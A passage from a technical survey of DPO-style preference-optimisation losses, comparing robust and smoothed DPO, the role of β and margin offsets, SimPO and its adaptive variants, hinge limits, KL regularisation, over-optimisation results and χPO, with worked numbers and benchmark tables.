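Smoothing makes the policy less confident. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) does the opposite and tries to undo the effect of noise. If ℓ(ρ) is the DPO loss, the robust loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(ρ) − εℓ(−ρ)] / (1 − 2ε)

The minus sign makes the effects of label errors cancel on average. A correct label has probability 1 − ε and contributes the expression above. A flipped label has probability ε and contributes the same expression with ρ and −ρ exchanged. When these are averaged, the terms in ℓ(−ρ) cancel, and the terms in ℓ(ρ) have a total coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average loss on noisy labels is therefore the same as the average DPO loss on clean ones.

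With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the three versions have these best margins for a pair:

| Share of recorded labels for the first response | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 15.2 | infinite |
| 100% | infinite | 22 | infinite |

If 10% of labels are flipped, a unanimous preference appears in the data as a 90% preference. Robust DPO corrects this back to 100%, which also restores the infinite margin that IPO was designed to avoid.

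When each pair has only one label, robust DPO can increase the margins without limit. Its gradient weight, β[σ(−βρ) + ε/(1 − 2ε)], always stays above the positive constant βε/(1 − 2ε). A policy that can fit every label separately will therefore keep increasing the margins at a steady rate instead of slowing down, and the loss will fall towards minus infinity. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded. Robust DPO also pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on pairs with flipped labels, and relies on correct labels to outweigh them. In theory, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times at 40%.

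Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses in 2024 by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs that a sentiment classifier had labelled, and flipped 40% of the labels. They scored each policy by the classifier's average rating of its reviews.

| Loss | After 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |
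| Hinge, with a reference model | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The ranking follows from the best scaled margin under each loss. With 60% of labels correct, this margin is infinite for robust DPO, 1 for the hinge loss and 0.41 for DPO. It is about 0.1 for conservative DPO and IPO, assuming that conservative DPO used ε = 0.4 and that IPO took the form given in the paper, which has half the usual target. If all the methods used the same β, those that allowed larger margins scored higher. The task suits large margins because the true preferences are one-sided and the score does not penalise distance from the reference model. The test also flipped labels at random at a single rate, exactly as robust DPO assumes, whereas human labellers probably disagree more about close pairs than about obvious ones.

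On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with ε set to 0.1, the differences were smaller. Robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B over the SFT model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. Xu and colleagues tested smoothing for DPO on three newer models and found that it lowered the instruction-following score on all of them, by one percentage point on average.

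Afzali and colleagues give doubtful labels less weight. A small model estimates the probability q that the chosen response is better, and the pair's loss is multiplied by 2q − 1, so a 60% label has a weight of 0.2 and a 90% label has a weight of 0.8. A positive weight changes how fast the pair's margin moves but not the margin that minimises its loss. The best margin for an isolated pair is therefore still infinite under weighted DPO, whereas label smoothing with ε = 1 − q would give a finite one that matches the estimated preference.

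## What the temperature and the target margin control

In every formula above for the best margin, β is in the denominator, so with a larger β the policy needs to change less to reach that margin. But β also multiplies the gradient, so a larger β can make the policy change faster. Which effect dominates depends on the optimiser and the length of training.

### How β affects the margin and the gradient

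If 73% of people prefer the chosen response, the log-odds are about 1 and the best margin under the logistic loss is about 1/β. That is 2 for β = 0.5, 10 for β = 0.1 and 100 for β = 0.01. The preference is equally strong in each case, but the margin that represents it grows as β shrinks. The hinge loss has the same target margins for these values of β.

The gradient weight at the start of training is proportional to β under both losses. With plain gradient descent, the first update with β = 0.5 is therefore 50 times as large as with β = 0.01. For an isolated pair with unanimous labels, the growth formulas from the previous section give these margins:

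| Loss | β | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 24.9 |
| Logistic | 0.1 | 4.4 | 45.7 | 92.1 |
| Logistic | 0.01 | 0.5 | 44.3 | 457 |
| Hinge | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hinge | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hinge | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Under both losses, β = 0.01 gives the smallest margin at t = 100 and the largest at t = 1,000,000. Lowering β so that the policy can move further may therefore make it move less if training stops early.

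Adam behaves differently because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RePO* that a constant factor such as β in front of the gradient then has little effect. The rest of the logistic weight, σ(−βρ), is larger at any positive margin when β is smaller. A smaller β therefore gives a larger margin throughout training, although the difference is slight at first because σ(−βρ) is then close to one half for every β.

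β controls how unequally the logistic loss weights different pairs, and Adam doesn't cancel this effect. A pair at ρ = −10 has e^(10β) times the weight of a pair at ρ = 10. This ratio is 1.1 for β = 0.01, 2.7 for β = 0.1 and 148 for β = 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe a larger β as placing more trust in the preference labels, since it penalises misclassified pairs more heavily.

### Why descriptions of β seem to contradict each other

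Hugging Face's TRL documentation says that β controls "the strength of the preference signal". The same page's list of settings says that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. The first description fits the gradient, and the second fits the policy that training approaches if it runs long enough.

A comment in the DPO code from Cerebras, an AI hardware company, says that the loss ignores the reference model as β approaches zero. This is true of the optimum. In the earlier example with a reference gap of −12 and a 73% preference, the optimal policy's gap is −2 at β = 0.1 but 88 at β = 0.01, so the reference model matters much less at the smaller β. At exactly β = 0, however, the logistic loss is log 2 for every policy and its gradient is zero, so training would leave the policy identical to the reference model.

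Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue that β only changes the steepness of the sigmoid and doesn't shift the points where training settles. Their equation contradicts this, because β also appears inside the sigmoid. When one response is preferred 73% of the time, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss-minimising margin from 10 to 20. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DPO's score on the MT-Bench chat benchmark varied sharply with β. The score was fairly good at β = 0.01 but fell below the SFT model's score at some other values.

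### Separate values for sampling and for the loss

The derivation of DPO uses the same β for the KL penalty and the loss. In RSO, Liu and colleagues use β to control which responses enter the training data and a separate parameter, γ, to multiply ρ in the loss. The hinge loss then has a target margin of 1/γ.

The data is built in two steps. The SFT model generates 64 candidate responses to each prompt, then a sampling procedure keeps eight. It accepts a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the candidate's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. This approximates sampling from π*, the best policy for that reward. A candidate with a reward 1 below the maximum is accepted 82% of the time at β = 5, 14% at β = 0.5 and about two times in a billion at β = 0.05. A small β is therefore suitable only if the reward model is reliable.

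On the Reddit TL;DR summaries, Liu and colleagues kept the sampling β at 0.5 and tried γ = 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, which correspond to hinge targets of 200, 20 and 2. The highest win rate came from γ = 0.05. With γ fixed at that value, a sampling β of 0.5 beat 0, 0.05 and 5. The best γ was thus a tenth of the best sampling β, whereas DPO's derivation would make them equal.

The values tested were a factor of ten apart, so the true optimum could be some distance from 0.05. The win rates came from the same ranking model that had labelled the training pairs.

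### Offsets in the logistic and hinge losses

An offset m is a number subtracted from the scaled margin inside the loss. The logistic loss becomes log(1 + exp(−(βρ − m))), and its gradient weight becomes βσ(m − βρ). The hinge loss already contains an offset of 1, and replacing that with m gives max(0, m − βρ). With β = 0.1, the gradient weights are:

| Margin ρ | Logistic, m = 0 | Logistic, m = 1 | Hinge, m = 1 | Hinge, m = 2 |
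|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 | 0 | 0 |

In the logistic loss with β = 0.1, an offset of m = 1 shifts the whole curve to the right by m/β = 10. The weight is still positive at every margin, so the offset doesn't create a stopping point. Late in training, it makes the margin of an isolated pair with unanimous labels about 10 larger. In the hinge loss, the offset sets the stopping point at m/β, so raising m from 1 to 2 moves the target from 10 to 20.

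When labels disagree, an offset also moves the best logistic margin away from the log-odds. With a 73% preference, the best scaled margin is 1 without an offset and about 1.65 with m = 1. The increase is smaller than the offset because the minority labels have the same offset and push the margin in the opposite direction.

Doubling both m and β in the hinge loss leaves the target unchanged and doubles the gradient, but Adam mostly cancels that increase. So only the ratio m/β matters much in practice for the hinge loss. In the logistic loss, β also matters separately, because m/β sets where the weight falls to half its maximum and β sets how sharply it falls.

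In DPO, the reference model's threshold for each pair is also an offset. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025, *AMaPO*) and Liao and colleagues both define this offset as β times the reference model's log-probability gap. For the earlier gaps of 3 and −12, the offsets at β = 0.1 are 0.3 and −1.2.

### SimPO's fixed offset

Meng, Xia and Chen introduced Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), the reference-free loss from the previous section, in 2024. It uses the same offset for every pair. If |y| is the number of tokens in a response, the policy's per-token gap is

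M = log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l|

and the loss is log(1 + exp(−(βM − m))).

Suppose a 300-token chosen response has a log-probability of −240 and a 100-token rejected response has −110. The per-token averages are −0.8 and −1.1, so M is 0.3 in favour of the chosen response, although its total log-probability is lower by 130. Because per-token averages need a larger β, Wu and colleagues used β = 10 for SimPO, with m/β equal to 0.3 for Llama 3 8B and 0.4 for Gemma 2 9B.

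The symbol γ has different meanings in different papers. It is the offset m in SimPO, m/β in Wu and colleagues' notation, and the factor that multiplies ρ in RSO.

Liao and colleagues report that removing the offset makes SimPO worse, and cite the SimPO paper as finding that adding one to DPO makes almost no difference. This may be because every pair in DPO starts at ρ = 0, so an offset has much the same effect as longer training, whereas SimPO's pairs start at different values of M. Without an offset and with β = 10, a SimPO pair that starts at M = 0.5 has a σ of only 0.007, so it barely affects training. With m = 3, σ is 0.12.

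### Offsets that differ between pairs

In the earlier example from combinatorial optimisation, the weight σ was 0.50 for a pair whose rewards differed by 10 and 0.92 for a pair whose rewards differed by 0.01. Using the reward gap as the offset raises the first weight to almost 1 and leaves the second at 0.92.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell's *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (ODPO, 2024) uses this idea, with a larger offset when the chosen response has a larger lead in reward. Meta had already used a similar offset in the loss for Llama 2's reward model, though some papers wrongly describe it as part of the loss that trained the policy.

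Later methods calculate the offset from the policy's current behaviour, so they need no extra labels. Deng and colleagues argue that a fixed offset wastes effort on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, and that DPO's reference model can also produce a negative offset, which weakens the update on a pair the policy ranks wrongly. Their method, AMaPO, starts from SimPO's scaled gap βM and compares each pair with the rest of its batch. If s is the pair's scaled gap, and μ and d are the batch's mean and standard deviation, the method computes

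g = max(0, μ(μ − s)/d)

The offset is βe^g if g is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose β = 3, close to the value that worked best for Llama 3 8B, and μ and d are both 1. A pair with s = 0.9 then has an offset of 3.3 and a σ of 0.92, while a pair with s = 1.1 has no offset and a σ of 0.25. The result resembles a hinge loss whose target moves with the batch average, except that pairs above the target keep some weight. The formula works as intended only while μ is positive. If μ is negative, the pairs with above-average gaps get the offsets.

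Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, bases the offset on how much the prompt raises the probability of each response. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is log π_θ(y|x) − log π_θ(y), where π_θ(y) is the response's probability without the prompt. Subtracting the second term is meant to discount generic phrases such as "That's a great question", which are likely after almost any prompt. If Δ is the chosen response's mutual information minus the rejected one's, the offset is

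m_min + (m_max − m_min) · exp(−max(0, Δ))

A pair with Δ at or below zero gets the maximum offset. At Δ = 3, the offset is 5% of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

Both papers evaluated their methods on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the trained model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning before preference optimisation, and "Instruct" models were the developers' released chat versions.

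| Method | Offset | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | From the reference model | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | Fixed | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| AMaPO | From the batch | 24.3% | 34.5% | 26.4% | 46.1% |
| RMiPO | From mutual information | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

The adaptive offsets beat SimPO's fixed one by 0.8 to 6 percentage points. The two papers give identical figures for DPO and SimPO, which suggests that at least one of them reused published results. For α-DPO, another adaptive method, the papers' figures differ by 3.8 points on Mistral 7B Base and 2.9 points on Llama 3 8B Base, which is as large as many of the gains in the table.

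The choice of judge also affects how DPO and SimPO compare. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge the models that SimPO's developers had released. DPO then beat SimPO on both base models, by 9.4% to 6.8% for Llama 3 8B and by 5.1% to 4.3% for Mistral 7B, but SimPO stayed ahead on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

It is also unclear how much the particular formulas contribute. When Deng and colleagues removed parts of AMaPO, the win rate on Llama 3 8B Base fell in every case, from 26.3% to between 20.7% and 24.8%. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, three of the four reduced versions had higher win rates than the full method (47.1% to 48.6%, against 46.1%), although the full method had the best MT-Bench score. RMiPO's closest competitor, SimPER, has no settings to tune and scored within 0.6 points of it on all four models.

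Liao and colleagues say that RMiPO reduces training time by more than 15%. This is true relative to DPO and its variants, which took about eight hours or more, compared with 6.75 for RMiPO. SimPO took 6.17 hours, so the saving comes from dropping the reference model rather than from adapting the offset. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that RMiPO still needs a reasonable β.

### The hinge loss as a limit of the logistic loss

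A logistic loss with an offset has no stopping point, but a large β can make it behave almost as if it had one. If T = m/β, the loss is log(1 + exp(−β(ρ − T))). Dividing by β and letting β grow while T stays fixed gives

(1/β) · log(1 + exp(−β(ρ − T))) → max(0, T − ρ)

which is a hinge loss with a target margin of T. The two sides differ most at ρ = T, by log(2)/β. With T = 10, the gradient weights divided by β are:

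| Margin ρ | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

The offset m has to grow in proportion to β. If m stayed fixed, T would shrink towards zero.

Wu and colleagues apply this limit to SimPO. Their method, RePO, uses the loss max(0, T − M), where M is the per-token gap and T, the only setting, is chosen between 0 and 1. As β grows, the SimPO gradient divided by β converges to the RePO gradient. Wu and colleagues describe the SimPO gradient itself as converging, but it grows without bound. With Adam, the extra factor of β makes little difference.

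They first varied β in SimPO over 1, 3, 5 and 10 while keeping T fixed. Results improved as β rose and then levelled off, close to where RePO ended up. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, data ranked by a stronger reward model | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.3% | 40.2% | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 30.2% | 43.8% | 55.6% | 72.4% |
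| RePO | 30.4% | 46.7% | 57.7% | 73.6% |

RePO leads SimPO by only 0.2 to 2.9 points, and by 0.2 to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with a language model as judge. The results support the simpler claim that SimPO loses little or nothing when a hinge replaces its logistic curve and β is removed. They don't show that every hinge loss would work as well. SLiC-HF also uses a hinge without a reference model, but it sums log-probabilities and adds a supervised term, and it reached only 26.9% on the first Llama 3 model.

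Wu and colleagues also replaced the logistic loss in DPO with a hinge, keeping the reference model. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 8B and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2 9B. A hybrid, RePO++, keeps the logistic weights below the target and sets them to zero above it. It scored 50.8% on Llama and 71.8% on Gemma, so neither the hinge nor the hybrid was better on both models.

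The target margin T matters more than these choices. RePO's results improved as T rose from 0, then worsened as it rose further. With T = 0.4, the share of pairs that were inactive because they were above the target rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run. Lowering the target from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the policy benefits from stronger updates early on, and that a lower target later limits overfitting.

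They also argue that the hinge makes training more robust to poor local minima because it is the closest convex approximation to counting wrong predictions. This seems doubtful, because the logistic loss is also convex in the margin, and neither loss is convex in the network's weights, which are what training changes.

### Pairs with a small difference in quality

Some datasets record a quality score for each response. Pang and colleagues call the difference between the two scores in a pair the margin, but it is a property of the data and is unrelated to ρ. In UltraFeedback, where language models gave the scores, this difference is less than 1 for about half of the 61,000 pairs.

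Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score difference and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The larger the difference, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2, and the larger ρ became. Labels are probably less reliable when the difference is small, but DPO treats all labels the same.

MixDPO applies DPO to the easier pairs, in order of increasing difficulty, and then applies supervised fine-tuning to the chosen responses of the 7,387 most difficult pairs. Supervised fine-tuning depends only on whether the chosen response is good, not on whether it is better than the rejected one. In an ablation, using supervised fine-tuning for the difficult pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than continuing with DPO on them or dropping them.

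| Llama 3 8B | DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.8% | 36.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.17 |

Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but MixDPO scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard. The improvement also depends on the threshold between easy and difficult pairs: raising it from a score difference of 0.5 to 1 reduced the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, below DPO's.

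These results partly conflict with the use of adaptive offsets. AMaPO and RMiPO push hardest on pairs that are difficult for the policy, and if many of those are nearly tied in quality, the largest updates go to the least reliable labels. An offset based on the reward gap, as in ODPO, pushes less on near-ties, but the logistic loss still pushes on them indefinitely.

### Software defaults

TRL uses the logistic loss by default, under the name "sigmoid". For the "hinge" option, Hugging Face's documentation describes β as the reciprocal of the margin, so the default β of 0.1 gives a target margin of 10. TRL's DPO settings have no separate offset, so changing the hinge target means changing β, which also rescales the gradient. With the default optimiser, AdamW, the main effect is the change in target.

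Cerebras, whose code is based on TRL, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β, which corresponds to hinge targets from 10 down to 2. Liu and colleagues' value of 0.05 is below that range. The Cerebras code uses the original form of IPO, so at β = 0.1 the IPO target is 5, half the hinge target.

Similar names can also refer to different losses. TRL's "sigmoid_norm" averages over tokens, as SimPO does, whereas Liu and colleagues use "sigmoid-norm" for the ordinary DPO loss, which normalises by dividing by the reference model's probabilities.

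The "reward margin" in TRL's training logs is βρ, not ρ. A logged value of 1 means a margin of 10 when β = 0.1 but only 2 when β = 0.5, so comparing two runs with different β requires dividing each logged value by that run's β.

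## How far the trained policy moves from the reference model

DPO's derivation starts from an objective equal to the reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, but its loss has no separate KL term. Only the shape of the loss, the value of β and the length of training can therefore keep the policy near the reference model.

### The penalty at small margins

Tang and colleagues look for the missing penalty by expanding the loss around ρ = 0, where training starts. Averaged over the pairs in the dataset, the loss is approximately

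f(0) + f′(0)β · E[ρ] + ½f″(0)β² · E[ρ²]

Here f′(0) and f″(0) are the slope and curvature of f at zero. The slope is negative for all six losses studied, so the linear term falls as the margins rise. The quadratic term rises as a margin moves away from zero in either direction, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | Curvature ÷ slope (size) | Effect at large margins |
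|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 | Pushes the margin back down |
| Truncated squared, max(0, 1 − βρ)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | Stops |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | Pushes up, ever more weakly |
| Logistic (DPO) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Pushes up, ever more weakly |
| Savage, 1/(1 + exp(βρ))² | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | Pushes up, ever more weakly |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | Stops |

The expansion is exact for the squared loss. Near zero, every other smooth loss behaves like IPO with β multiplied by the ratio in the fourth column. DPO with β = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO with β = 0.05, which has a target margin of 20.

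The expansion becomes less accurate as agreement among the labels increases. If 60% of people prefer the first response, it gives a best logistic margin of 4, close to the exact value of 4.1. At 80% agreement it gives 12 instead of 13.9, and at 99% it gives 19.6 instead of 46. With unanimous labels, under the expansion the margin stops growing at 20, but the logistic loss still has about a quarter of its initial gradient weight there.

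The expansion fails for the hinge loss, which is linear below its target margin and so has no quadratic term. Only the kink at ρ = 1/β restrains the policy, and an expansion around zero does not capture it.

Tang and colleagues argue that how each loss behaves at large margins determines the natural strength of its regularisation. In Azar and colleagues' three-response example, with β = 1, the exponential and Savage losses led to the same policy as DPO, which puts all its probability on one response, while the other three losses kept the policy closer to the reference model. A developer would need a larger β with the logistic loss than with the squared or hinge loss to keep the policy equally close to the reference model.

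### Margins on the dataset and KL on the policy's own samples

Even where the quadratic term exists, it averages ρ² over pairs in a fixed dataset, whereas the KL penalty averages the log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy.

Tang and colleagues show that the two penalties would agree if the pairs came from the policy. The gradient of ½ρ² is ρ∇ρ. For two responses sampled independently from the policy, multiplying this out gives four terms. The two cross terms average to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Each of the remaining two terms equals the gradient of the KL divergence. (The published derivation loses a factor of two, which does not affect the direction.)

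If the SFT model generated the pairs, this condition holds at the first step of training, when the policy and the SFT model are the same, and holds less well as the policy moves away from that model. It never holds if other models generated the pairs.

In a small numerical example, the reference model is a mixture of three bell curves, the dataset comes from a different mixture, and the policy can only shift the reference distribution sideways. The KL divergence and the dataset penalty are both zero when the shift is zero. However, the dataset penalty also has local minima at shifts far from zero, so gradient descent could settle at one of them while the KL divergence remained large.

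Tang and colleagues measured the dataset penalty and the KL divergence while training a 700-million-parameter T5 model to summarise. The penalty stayed small and moved with the KL divergence when β was large, but it grew quickly and its relation to the KL divergence became unreliable when β was small.

They also warn that KL varied by an order of magnitude more than the dataset penalty, which would make KL hard to control. Their figures support this only in absolute terms. In the range where the two moved together, KL rose from about 0.3 to 32 and the dataset penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2, so both grew by a factor of about 100.

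### How an unseen response can gain probability

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset compares only two of them.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | ρ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Policy B | 6% | 2% | 92% | 1.1 | 1.23 |

Both policies make the chosen response three times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same margin. Any loss of the form f(βρ) is therefore the same for both, whatever β is. But 92% of the time, policy B writes a response that nobody has judged, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 12 times as large.

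This is consistent with the theorem that a pairwise loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimum. With β = 1, policy B's implicit rewards for the three responses are −1.9, −3.0 and 1.5. These rewards fit the single comparison as well as policy A's rewards of 0.4, −0.7 and 0, and policy B is the optimal RLHF policy under them. The theorem does not determine which of the equally good reward functions training will find. In RLHF, a separate reward model scores the unseen response whenever the policy generates it, and the KL penalty applies to the same samples, but pairwise training has neither check.

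*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) argues that infinitely many policies can minimise the same loss, because a dataset covers a tiny share of the possible responses, and that some of these policies give a high probability to responses outside the data. In the paper's example, two responses are compared twice and each is preferred once. The loss is lowest whenever the two have equal log-ratios, so with a uniform reference model, a policy that almost always writes a third response can reach the same minimum as one that splits 50/50 between the two.

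They say that conflicting labels can satisfy the condition for this freedom, but the condition can also hold without any conflict. Lowering the log-probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves every margin unchanged and shifts the lost probability to other responses.

Starting from the reference model did not keep training away from the bad solutions in a toy problem that Rafailov and colleagues studied. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions three times, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability went to sequences outside the pair and became concentrated on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs differed considerably, which is consistent with the loss not determining where the probability goes. Using a single pair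 deliberately exaggerates the problem. In a language model, responses share many words and patterns, so training on one pair also affects similar responses that the dataset does not contain.

### The 2024 summarisation experiments with six losses

Measuring how this affects quality requires a score that training does not optimise directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced an inexpensive one for RLHF. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers and trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold model's score. Optimising too hard against the imperfect model can reduce the gold score, an effect called over-optimisation.

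Tang and colleagues adapted this method to pairwise losses in 2024. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons of summaries, then used it to relabel the training pairs and judge the results. They trained much smaller T5 policies with each of the six losses for 20,000 steps, at two learning rates and a range of β values, and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Each test compared the checkpoint with a fixed policy that they had trained online against the same preference model.

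For every loss, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The six curves looked similar and peaked at about the same height and KL divergence. Tang and colleagues conclude that a developer can reach a given level of performance with any of the losses by choosing β and the number of steps. The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak than the others, though they note that the difference might not be statistically significant. The win rates came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points near 50%, too large to detect small differences. The prompts also came from the training set.

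The squared and truncated squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The best β for DPO's logistic loss is uncertain, because the same paper also describes β ≈ 1 as best when discussing DPO's performance across training. At β = 0.01, DPO's KL divergence easily became large and the win rate fell. At β = 100, the policy stayed too close to its starting point to improve much.

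The choice of loss hardly affected the KL divergence when β was small. When β was large, the policy stayed closest to the reference model with the squared and truncated squared losses, moved furthest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, and fell in between with the hinge loss. Neither theoretical explanation fully accounts for this order. If curvature at zero determined how far the policy moved, the exponential loss would have matched the squared loss, and the hinge loss would have allowed the most movement. If behaviour at large margins determined it, the exponential loss would rank where it did, but the hinge loss would have kept the policy as close to the reference model as the truncated squared loss did.

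In a second test, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 compare each policy's summaries with the SFT model's on 2,000 examples. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, the losses performed about equally well. For some losses, the best β fell by a factor of ten or more when the labels and the judge changed, so it is risky to copy a value from one experiment to another.

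### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

Rafailov and colleagues studied the same effect across model sizes in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss with seven values of β for each loss. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

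As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. In the runs with little regularisation, the win rate was usually highest after a quarter of the data, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. With 128 pairs per batch, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. Over-optimisation can therefore begin well before the policy has seen every pair once, so memorising labels over repeated passes is not its only cause.

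DPO and the hinge loss behaved alike. IPO reached a lower KL divergence at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, which fits the earlier finding that a squared loss constrains the policy most of the three at a given β. These results don't show that IPO gives better summaries at the same KL divergence, and Tang and colleagues' overlapping curves suggest that any such advantage is small.

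The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did under the same settings, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. In smaller experiments with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO and the hinge loss showed the same rise and fall.

Gao and colleagues had described the gold score in RLHF with a formula based on d, the square root of the KL divergence:

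R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold score with the win rate and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results support a peak but not this particular formula.

Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor reward accuracy predicted the win rate, so a developer monitoring only those metrics would miss over-optimisation. Penalising length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still fell at high KL and may have fallen faster. Length seems to be one of the features that policies exploit. It explained more of the variation in log-ratios for smaller models and for runs held closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest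 that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is held close to the reference model.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, later trained Pythia models of the same three sizes on the same task with online reinforcement learning, which applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses. Their KL-penalised runs with the two larger models remained stable, and the largest model kept a small KL divergence from the reference model. These results are consistent with the penalty being more effective when it is measured on the policy's own samples. The evidence is limited because each setting had a single run and the judge was a different model, GPT-4o mini.

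### χPO's stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty would be too weak even if a pairwise loss enforced it perfectly. They are concerned with coverage, meaning whether the responses a policy writes are common enough in the data for the learned reward to be reliable. They measure coverage by averaging the probability ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own samples, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

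The KL divergence can be small even when some probability ratios between the policy and the reference model are large, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in 100,000 samples, and the policy writes it 10% of the time. If the other responses keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only 0.83, but the average ratio over the policy's samples is about 1,000. A dataset of 10,000 responses from the reference model would probably not contain this response, so its reward would be little more than a guess.

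The method they propose, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which grows in step with the average ratio. In practice this takes a one-line change to DPO. If z is a response's probability ratio, χPO replaces log z with

φ(z) = z + log z

When a response becomes 50 times as likely as it was under the reference model, its log-ratio rises from 0 to 3.9, and χPO's φ rises from 1 to 53.9. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward therefore grows by 0.39 under DPO and by 5.3 under χPO. The χPO loss is thus already small without the response gaining much more probability.

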